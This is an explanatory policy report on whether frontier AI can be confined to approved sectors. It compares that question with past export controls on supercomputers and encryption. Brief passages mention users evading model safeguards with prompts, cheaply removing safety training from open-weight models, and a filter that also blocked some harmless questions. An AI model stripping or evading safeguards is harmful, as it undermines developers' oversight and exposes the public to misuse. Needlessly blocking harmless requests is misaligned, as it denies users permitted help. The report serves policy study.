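# Could frontier AI stay confined to a few approved sectors, and what would follow?

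## What it would mean to confine frontier AI

Confining frontier AI means letting only approved sectors or organisations use the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is an open question how long companies and governments could maintain such limits and what the limits would change. A mild form already exists. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to all users, while Mythos has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology and is available to organisations that apply and pass a check.

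The main reason to confine frontier AI is fear of misuse. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, and some of the biology used to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. But a general-purpose model is useful to almost everyone, so a developer that holds one back also withholds those benefits.

### How a developer controls a model it hosts

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet. Every request comes through an account that the developer can inspect or close. The account is a *control point*, meaning the thing a restriction acts on. For other technologies, the control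 point has been a machine, a material or a licence.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, tighten the safeguards, or withdraw the model. With an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, the developer can do none of this to downloaded copies. Removing the safeguards from such a copy is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to a closed model through a service that let customers train it further, but the provider of such a service can detect the attempt and cut off the customer.

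The theory behind hosted control predates the current models. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information (a file one can inspect and copy) and a tool (something that writes essays or code), and that hosting lets people use the tool without getting the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A *structured access* scheme needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building their own version without them.

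Publishing a model with parts withheld gives its developer much less control over how it is used than hosting it does. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People either could not use the chatbot at all, or found substitute code online and had full use of it. OpenAI, which hosted GPT-3, sorted the model's uses into some it generally allowed (pulling keywords out of a passage), some it banned (spam) and some it judged case by case (social media posts), and it could change the rules later.

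Hosting a model does not fully confine its capabilities. Thieves can steal the weights, users can get around the safeguards with prompts, and competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. This report uses *leakage* to mean any way a confined capability reaches unapproved people, including when an outsider develops it independently.

### Three kinds of confinement

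A developer with a control point still has to decide whom to let through, and the word "confinement" covers three quite different answers.

In a *lockdown*, only the developer and the government use the model. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects the United States to slide toward one. He expects officials to ask to see models early at first, and then to find reasons to slow their release.

Under *sector confinement*, only organisations in listed fields can use a model. Toh and Jain propose limiting the most capable systems to defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. National AI safety institutes or a standards body would set the terms, whereas today developers mostly set their own. Anthropic's first Mythos model was also initially limited to a handful of organisations, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version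 followed less than three months later.

That public version is an example of *capability confinement*, in which everyone uses the model but only vetted users get its dangerous capabilities. *Vetted access* means use that begins only after the developer or a government has checked the user. When Fable first came out in June, a filter sent questions on restricted topics to an older, weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions the filter caught were harmless. The arrangement depends on the filter working, which is why an Amazon report on ways around Fable's safeguards led to the US export controls that interrupted access to both models that month, according to HLTH (2026).

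A hospital that wants help with its software would get no access to the model in a lockdown. Under sector confinement, it would get access only if hospitals were on the approved list. Under capability confinement, it would get every capability except writing cyberattacks, and it could apply for that too.

Most arguments in the debate apply well to only one or two of these arrangements. Leicht worries that a lockdown concentrates power in the executive and the intelligence agencies. That concern applies much less to a scheme in which the public has the model and only some security work needs a permit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, object to governments deciding what companies may release, so their objection applies to lockdown and any compulsory form of sector confinement. They accept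 that restricting access might help in the short run, and they call Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic supplied Mythos to defenders, important but insufficient.

Sebastian Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, wants something modelled on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. He fears that a Chinese developer will match Mythos and publish the weights, giving every criminal organisation access to the model. All three arrangements would stop working against misuse once an equivalent model was free to download. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison because AI has far wider uses, no essential input is easy to withhold, and its strategic effect is gradual. These are objections to a treaty about who may possess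 the technology, and most of them don't apply to a company asking its customers for identification.

### Choosing how much to restrict

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a report on how a developer should choose who gets access to AI cyber capabilities. IAPS calls its approach *differential access*, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The report and its short companion for governments, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, both divide the choice into three levels.

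| Level | Which capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers get them too, with little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Users in tiers, with more for those who pass stricter checks | Vetting is slow and complicated, and small organisations may fall behind |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as hacking skill at the level of a state | A few selected defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if an attacker obtains an equivalent |

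The "promote access" approach does not confine frontier AI. "Manage access" is close to capability confinement. In the report's sample scheme, a major software supplier gets the full model with minimal safeguards, a smaller security firm can build a demonstration attack but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target, and the public gets a version with the safeguards on. "Deny by default" looks like a very narrow sector confinement, and its most extreme form is a lockdown.

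The choice starts from what the model can do. IAPS would rather start from real-world risk, but estimating that requires knowing how attackers and defenders would respond, so its report uses capability as a proxy. The scale runs from the skills of a technical non-expert to those of a well-resourced state. A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that is mediocre at most hacking tasks but superb at one is rated superb.

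IAPS would then choose defenders based on whether an organisation can use the capability securely and how much the rest of society depends on that organisation. A software supplier does well on both counts, since one repair protects all of its customers. IAPS says some defenders should get access even at the strictest level, because attackers may obtain a similar capability anyway, from an open-weight model or by theft, and a ban that included defenders would leave them without the capability to respond. For the same reason, the levels are not permanent. Once open-weight models match a capability, IAPS says, a developer may do better to promote that capability, because restricting it then mostly hampers the defenders the restriction was meant to favour.

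### Five questions for every case

Governments have restricted the civilian use of powerful technologies before, including supercomputers, encryption, high-resolution satellite images, made-to-order DNA and uranium enrichment. None is a close match for AI, but the same questions apply to each.

1. *What was the control point?* Inspectors can find a factory, and customs officers can stop a crate. A restriction on a file needs somebody who can keep the file from moving at all.

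2. *Who was approved?* This includes who drew up the list. A short list is easier to police and leaves more people out, while each name added to a long one is another possible source of leakage.

3. *How easily could people copy the thing?* Information is the worst case. As Shevlane notes, whoever shares it cannot take it back, and the recipients can pass it on. Weights copy like any other file, but access to a hosted model does not, which is much of the reason for hosting.

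4. *Who else could make it?* Officials who administer export rules speak of *foreign availability*, the supply of an equivalent product by countries outside the restriction. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Kapoor and Narayanan add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that the core techniques are well known and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Mallaby disagrees, at least in part: training a frontier model takes huge clusters of chips, which are visible and which a government can regulate. I think both can be right, since few organisations can train a new frontier model and far more can run one that already exists.

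5. *Who lost by the restriction?* For a technology with one main use the losers may be few. For a general-purpose one they include schools, small firms and researchers with no particular interest in hacking or pathogens. Open release does not fix every imbalance, though. Shevlane observes that a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how anybody else does.

### Why duration is a poor test by itself

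The list leaves out how long a restriction lasted because that means little unless we know what the restriction was for. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this is especially important for AI. Training the best model of the moment costs more and more, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

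A rule aimed at the frontier, such as one to keep rivals from training the very best model, therefore only has to cover a small number of enormous data centres. A rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year, which makes it more invasive and less effective. Toh and Jain mix the two by reserving their top tier for systems at or near the frontier, which moves as models improve, while wanting tests for dangerous capabilities to count most in deciding which systems qualify. A model that could help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models have overtaken it.

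Toner concludes that restrictions are better used to create an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Trying to hold back a fixed capability indefinitely is, in Toner's view, the wrong goal. Modest delays and earlier forecasts of a capability both lengthen the buffer. Toner does not promise that this will be enough, and says it may well not be if several new threats arrive within a few years.

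Leicht is less sure that leakage would inevitably defeat confinement. A government that controlled the best AI could maintain a lockdown by using it to monitor chips, watch the developers who are catching up, and pull further ahead. Nobody has tried this, and its success would depend on the kind of surveillance that makes Toner reject indefinite nonproliferation.

The length of the buffer is also in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at a few months at most, while Mallaby, in the June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, put Chinese developers eight months behind American ones. Eight months is plenty of time for a software company to patch a known flaw, though perhaps not for every water utility to install the patch. It is far too short to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of the defences Toner mentions. Whether an eight-month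 delay counts as a success also depends on what the government wanted. If it wanted time for repairs and used it, the delay worked even if anyone can download an equivalent model in the ninth month, but the delay is not enough if the aim was to keep the capability from terrorists for good.

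## Supercomputers: weapons laboratories first, then universities and foreign buyers

A supercomputer is one of the fastest scientific computers of its day. In 1982 there were only about 50 in the world, and American firms had made almost all of them. Most American academics couldn't afford to use one, and many foreign buyers needed a licence from the US government. Over the next twenty years the government paid for academics to use supercomputers and repeatedly raised the speed above which foreign buyers needed a licence.

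### The shortage on American campuses

No law stopped American universities from buying supercomputers, but they were short of them. A panel chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax for the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) traced the shortage to the early 1970s (Lax, 1982, *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering*). In 1972 the NSF ended its programme for university computing facilities, and at about the same time IBM, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department, stopped giving universities generous discounts. No American campus had a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of those years, though researchers at several foreign universities could use one.

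The panel's partial inventory of machines installed or on order lists eleven Cray-1s, the leading American model, for weapons research at three national laboratories. Five oil companies and four universities had one supercomputer each.

Access also depended on a researcher's field. Fusion and atmospheric science had national centres that outsiders could reach over a network, and the one for atmospheric research served more than 900 people from 80 institutions in a year. Researchers in fields where computing had to be paid for out of individual grants had hardly any access, even while the supercomputers at Minnesota and Colorado State had time to spare. The result looked a lot like sector confinement, although nobody had drawn up a list of approved sectors.

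Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, described the effects in a paper printed with Lax's report. Astrophysicists who needed a big computer went to the weapons laboratories, and many became employees there. Later they went to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, which had a Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics. Visits lasted from a few days to a few months, so people worked 100-hour weeks and often could not look at their results until they had left. Smarr was arguing for universities to get their own machines, and he called most of this anecdotal, but he named seven astrophysicists, including himself, who had made long visits to Munich within two years.

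The panel wanted a national network, with more supercomputers at existing centres, at other government laboratories or at universities. In the first phase of the NSF's programme, from September 1984 to October 1986, researchers got supercomputer time over dial-up lines, according to programme papers at the Computer History Museum (2017). In the second phase the NSF set up its own centres. It chose Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and the University of California at San Diego, according to Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U*, and spent $200 million on machines that some 30 other schools would share over a network. Smarr took charge of the Illinois centre.

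The weapons laboratories lost nothing when researchers elsewhere gained access to supercomputers they didn't own. Customers use hosted AI models in the same way.

### Export licences by computing speed

Until the mid-1980s an American firm needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, explains that personal computers made this impractical because factories around the world were making millions of them and selling them through innumerable channels. Commerce removed its controls on the first PCs in January 1985 but kept them on the fastest computers, which few firms made and few customers could afford.

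By then Japanese firms were building supercomputers too, so in 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they switched to a speed threshold and defined a supercomputer as any machine that reached 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This rating came from a formula based on the hardware, mainly the speed of the processors and the length of the numbers they worked on. The formula ignored software, and nobody had to run a program to get the rating.

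In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, which McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, set out for Congress:

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters needed no licence.
- Tier 2 included South America, South Africa and the main south-east Asian countries. The limit was 10,000 MTOPS.
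- Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones.
- Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Exporters could expect a refusal.

A licence could require safeguards, which were stricter for riskier countries. The seller or the buyer's government might have to guard the machine around the clock, use auditing software to check records of its activity, or limit who could use it.

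The table shows the limit over time for the countries that became Tier 3. The 1995 estimates and forecasts in the right-hand column come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the other figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date adopted or announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Commercial machines for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some workstations were faster by early 1993 |
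| February 1994 | 1,500 | In mid-1995, machines of 4,000–5,000 were too widespread to control |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | 1995 forecast of the uncontrollable level for late 1996 or 1997: 7,500 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 1995 forecast for the end of the decade: over 16,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Linked groups of uncontrolled machines could exceed the limit |
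| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Intel Itanium chip: 6,500; a server with 32 of them: about 190,000 |
| No change by 2004 | 190,000 | New desktop computers: 6,000–12,000 |

On paper, an ordinary desktop in 2004 was therefore 30 to 60 times as fast as the 1991 definition of a supercomputer required. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold.

### India's Cray and the PARAM computers

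India wanted supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the same machine could help design nuclear weapons, or that the Soviet Union, which had close ties to India, might gain access to it. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for one $15 million machine, although India was asking for at least two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

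India first asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but settled for a less sophisticated machine days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, October 1987). A minister, K. Natwar Singh, told the Indian parliament that the Americans did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable" and that the machine India accepted, the XMP-14, met its needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

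The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*). The conditions kept out other Indians as well as foreigners. Cray officials defended the safeguards by citing complaints in Indian newspapers that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the machine, according to a press account reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray had an interest in saying that the safeguards worked, but a complaint from the people shut out is decent evidence that someone was enforcing the rules, at least against users who asked openly.

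In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a domestic supercomputer. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991 and linked many transputers, British-made chips designed to work in parallel.

The American refusal probably made PARAM more urgent and easier to fund, but it is hard to believe that India would otherwise have stayed out of the field. People often say the refusal caused the programme, and the order of events fits. India also had good reason to want a computer without the foreign guards that had just been imposed on its weather computer. A lack of computing power is a weaker explanation, because the minister had just told parliament that the XMP-14 was enough. Governments also pay for supercomputers when nobody has refused them anything. Japan had begun a project of about $200 million in the early 1980s, as Lax's panel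 noted with some alarm. PARAM also depended on cheap chips that engineers could link together, which had only recently come on the market.

India still wanted American machines after it built PARAM. India, Russia and China had all developed high-performance computers, but these were believed to have limited capabilities, according to *Export Controls*, 1998 testimony to Congress by the agency now called the Government Accountability Office. IBM installed a supercomputer at an Indian research institute in 1994 and had quadrupled its speed by June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, which describes the institute as a known missile site. Cray had returned to the Indian market by 1996, which annoyed local manufacturers.

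### The lower bound of controllability

To work out how fast a computer has to be before a government can realistically control it, Goodman and colleagues started from three premises: some important military problems need a supercomputer, some countries of concern can use one, and the machines have features that make control possible. If any of these is false, export limits are either pointless or unenforceable.

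The *lower bound of controllability* is the speed below which the third premise fails. It is the higher of two speeds: that of the fastest computer that nobody can effectively control, and that of the fastest computer that countries of concern already have from sources outside the restriction. Whether a computer is controllable depends on its size and power, how easily the owner can expand it, how many units exist, and how many firms make and sell it. A refrigerator-sized machine with thirty known owners is far easier to track than one that dealers sell by the thousand. The study put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, allowing up to two years for a new product's market to mature.

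The lower bound matters only if some uses worth protecting need computers above it. Goodman and colleagues marked, for each military use of computing, the slowest machine that could do the job in a useful time. Better algorithms lower that minimum over the years, while the lower bound keeps rising. Once the bound passes the minimum, an export limit can no longer deny anyone the computing for that job. This had already happened with the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS. Toner describes the same pattern in AI.

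In 1995, an export limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would still have been both enforceable and useful. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was at the top of the enforceable and useful range.

The military limit of 2,000 was well below the bound, so it depended on sellers knowing who their customers were, and it sometimes failed. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia, after several American refusals, reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers into a nuclear weapons centre. Moving them to a civilian site took two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which had to return it.

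These were failures to enforce the rule, but clusters were a worse problem because they got around it legally. A cluster is a group of separate computers linked by a network and software so that they can work on the same problem. A limit on exports of single machines does not stop a buyer from importing a hundred slower ones and linking them. Five computers of 6,500 MTOPS add up to more than the 28,000 limit of August 2000, although a real cluster loses some of that speed passing data between machines. Goodman and colleagues had warned that the controls could collapse if the industry moved to building blocks that could not be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report of December 2000, concluded that clustering had already made the system ineffective.

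American agencies disagreed about how well a cluster could substitute for a supercomputer. The State Department held that clusters had made high-performance computing impossible to control, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single supercomputer. Both were partly right. Without a manufacturer's software, the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of the work of running it by hand, and the cluster was less reliable. These drawbacks slow a weapons programme but do not stop one with patient engineers.

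### The case for higher limits

A 1998 law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the limit by addressing whether foreign firms sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the 190,000 limit failed on all three points.

The administration had told Congress that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. Officials said the industry had made its case informally.

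The administration's report contained little on military uses, though computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. It also said that such machines would be of little value to countries without the experience to use them, a group that did not include Russia or China. Little business was at stake. In 2001 American exporters applied for just 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15.

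GAO had also objected to earlier increases in the export-control threshold. The administration had defended the July 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO's *Export Controls* testimony pointed out that no law or regulation defined either term.

Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS by looking at the market and at what the government could still control. This is close to the lower-bound method, and a sensible way to avoid a rule nobody can enforce. But the law called for an assessment of what other countries could do with the machines. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had addressed that in 2001, when it judged that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. Three years later, the faster desktop computers on ordinary sale had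 a theoretical rating of 12,000 MTOPS.

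## Cryptography: export rules with exceptions for banks and other sectors

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption to anyone at home but usually needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. During the 1990s the government made exceptions for banks, and later for insurers, health organisations and online shops. These exceptions are the closest precedent for confining AI to approved sectors. The export rules were harder to enforce than the limits on the speed of exported supercomputers, because the product was often a program that fitted on a floppy disk.

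### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, armies, spies and diplomats were the main users of encryption. US law put it on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, strongly influenced licensing decisions.

In 1992 the software industry and the NSA agreed that companies could export a mass-market program after a quick review if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, therefore made a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to get.

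At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses (Bureau of Export Administration, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, 1996). Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key. They also had to file a business plan and report progress every six months. The bureau estimated that each plan would take 40 hours and each report eight.

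Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), a rule issued that September, putting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the site took precautions. The site had to check that every computer requesting the file was in the United States or Canada, warn the user about the rules and get an acknowledgement.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean to an attacker

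A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an attacker with no better method can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a Netscape session that a cryptographer had posted as a challenge. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, which together tried roughly 850,000 keys a second.

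The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, which the US government had adopted in 1977, lasted a little longer. In 1997, volunteers pooling their computers over the internet found a key after several months. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a single machine that cost less than $250,000 to design and build. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

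| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at the 1995 rate | Time to try them all at the 1998 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

On average, a search through all possible keys finds the right one halfway through. EFF's machine could have opened about 14,000 messages a day if each had its own 40-bit key, but only one every four or five days if the keys were 56 bits. A government could break either kind of key to read a single valuable secret, but the longer key made it far more expensive to read everybody's mail.

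### Banks first, then insurers, hospitals and shops

Banks needed strong encryption for transfers and cash machines before most other civilian users did. The Munitions List rules set looser limits on equipment made solely to encrypt transactions between banks, and the Commerce Department later left such equipment out of its encryption controls.

The September 1998 rule went much further, allowing exporters to send general-purpose encryption with keys of any length to banks and other financial institutions in 44 countries. The list included Switzerland, Singapore and Seychelles, but not India, Israel or South Korea. Once a product had passed a technical review, the exporter didn't need a licence for each sale. A bank could use the software for its own financial business and to deal with its customers, but customers could not use it to communicate with each other.

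Officials were comfortable with banks because banks keep records of transactions and produce them when the law requires them to. That probably explains the ban on messages between customers, since a bank might have no readable copy of those.

The White House had announced the next round of exceptions six days before the banking rule took effect. They covered insurers, health and medical organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to a summary reproduced by FAS (1998), a scientists' organisation. The policy also dropped the key recovery plans and allowed 56-bit exports to all countries except seven that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. A second rule with the same title, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), put the new exceptions into force on 31 December.

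| Who could receive keys of any length | Who was left out | Permitted use | Names reported to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and insurers in listed countries | Institutions elsewhere, apart from branches of approved ones | Financial business, including with customers | No |
| Health and medical organisations in listed countries | Foreign drug and biochemical manufacturers, foreign military medical bodies | Health and medical transactions | Twice a year |
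| Online merchants in listed countries | Foreign arms makers, foreign governments | Buying and selling goods and software, with related services | Twice a year |
| Subsidiaries of US companies, outside the seven countries | Other firms, unless licensed | Internal business, including developing products | No |

FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes the health sector as "strictly defined". Officials excluded drug and biochemical firms, presumably because some of their work could also serve a weapons programme. An online merchant could use the encrypted system to sell airline tickets, but not to offer general messaging or work on a joint engineering project.

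Most of the checking took place before the first sale. Government reviewers examined a product's cipher, its key lengths and how two computers agreed on a key. Exporters sent a copy of each application to a post office box near NSA headquarters. For merchant software, the bureau also suggested that exporters explain how the product would block strongly encrypted messages between customers.

After that, the government relied heavily on the exporter to judge whether a buyer fitted the definition. Reports on health organisations and merchants were due by 1 February and 1 August, so if a clinic bought the software in early February, the government might not learn of it for almost six months. Buyers could not pass the software on without permission, but the Commerce Department would have no record if they copied a disk and did so anyway.

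Browser makers enforced the banking exception more directly. From 1997, the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers contained 128-bit encryption but used it only when a website presented a special certificate, and otherwise used weak encryption. VeriSign, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, issued these certificates to approved institutions.

This resembles vetted access to AI, except that the strong encryption code was on every user's disk. So an Australian programmer could release a free patch, Fortify, that made the browser use strong encryption on ordinary sites too. Users can't patch a hosted AI model this way because they don't have a copy of it.

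### Why the list kept growing

Each exception made it harder to justify refusing the next applicant. Insurers handle money and keep records much as banks do, and the bureau extended the exception to them by changing its definition of a financial institution. Hospital records are at least as sensitive as bank statements. The administration said it wanted to encourage the growth of online shops, which could not reasonably ask customers to send credit card numbers under encryption that a student could break.

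The rules also treated companies that worked together differently. An American company could share strong encryption with its foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary's subcontractors and joint ventures needed a licence. Under the December rule, their applications would receive favourable treatment if the encryption was for protecting the American company's information.

Exporters meanwhile complained about the paperwork. The bureau had received comments from 45 people and organisations on its 1996 rule. Some pointed out that a company licensed to ship to 30 countries had to submit a new application to add one more, whereas the State Department had previously accepted a letter. The September 1998 rule allowed letters again, but each new sector still had its own definitions, exclusions and permitted uses.

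The list of approved sectors lasted about 16 months after the banking rule. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users. The exceptions for banks, health organisations and merchants were merged into this general permission, according to the rule text published by EFF (2000). Technical reviews and limits on sales to foreign governments remained.

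### The pressures that ended the controls

Strong encryption had been leaking abroad since at least 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case without charges in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later took a new version's code to Europe on paper and scanned it to rebuild the program.

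Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court instead. Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department had said this would require a licence. In a lawsuit filed in 1995, Bernstein argued that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was censorship. A trial judge agreed, and so did two of three appeal judges in May 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so no court made a final ruling on the argument.

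Foreign companies were also selling their own encryption products. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University and the security firm Network Associates counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The count weakened the claim that foreigners could get strong encryption only from the United States, though it didn't measure how many people used the products or how well they worked. Exporters had already asked the Commerce Department to consider foreign availability for encryption, as it did for other civilian goods with military uses.

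The software industry used these arguments to win support in Congress, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In September of that year, the administration announced that it would relax them itself. PGP had shown eight years earlier that encryption software could spread abroad despite the controls, so that alone cannot explain the timing. By 1999 the growth of online business had raised the cost of the rules, and the courts and Congress were threatening to remove them anyway.

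### What the government gained from delay

The best case for the controls is that they slowed the spread of strong encryption, even if they couldn't keep it from every spy and terrorist. A careful person could use a strong program like PGP, but most people and businesses, and quite a few officials, used whatever came with their computers. If that was weak encryption or none, the NSA could read a great deal of traffic for years after strong programs became available. The delay also gave the agency time to find other ways of collecting intelligence.

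In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, accepted part of this argument. It wanted the controls relaxed progressively but not abolished, with 56-bit encryption products made easily exportable at once. For stronger products, it proposed a form of vetted access, in which approved companies could get them quickly if they were willing to provide decrypted information when the law required it.

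The amount of intelligence the delay produced is largely secret, so outsiders cannot properly weigh it against lost sales and stolen data. The committee could judge this better than most critics because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings. It concluded that wider use of encryption would bring more benefits than harms, and that the public could debate the policy without access to classified information. These conclusions are good evidence against the broad controls, but they do not rule out a shorter or narrower delay.

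### The weak code that stayed behind

At the start of a secure connection, a browser and a website agree on an encryption method. Developers in the 1990s added weak "export-grade" methods to the options so that American products could connect to foreign ones. Many servers still offered those methods 15 years after the US government had stopped requiring them.

In March 2015 researchers including a team at INRIA announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening request to ask for an export-grade key. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made several browsers accept it although they had not asked for it. An attacker can break such a key by factoring a large number, which takes far less work than trying every possible 512-bit key. The factoring took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing. The sites used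 to demonstrate the attack included the NSA's.

Two months later, many of the same researchers described Logjam, an attack on export-grade Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. The attacker first spent about a week on calculations for a number that many servers shared. After that, breaking an individual connection took about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable.

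These attacks exposed people who had never bought an export product, including Americans whom the controls were supposed to protect. Withholding a capability from a hosted AI model would not necessarily leave similar weaknesses on other people's computers. The closer analogy would be a rule requiring developers to build a deliberate weakness into software everywhere.

### The NSA and cryptography research

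The NSA had tried to restrain research as well as products. In 1977 an agency employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could break the export rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. In 1980 the NSA tried to take over funding for some cryptography research from the National Science Foundation. This worried academics who expected the NSA to require secrecy in return.

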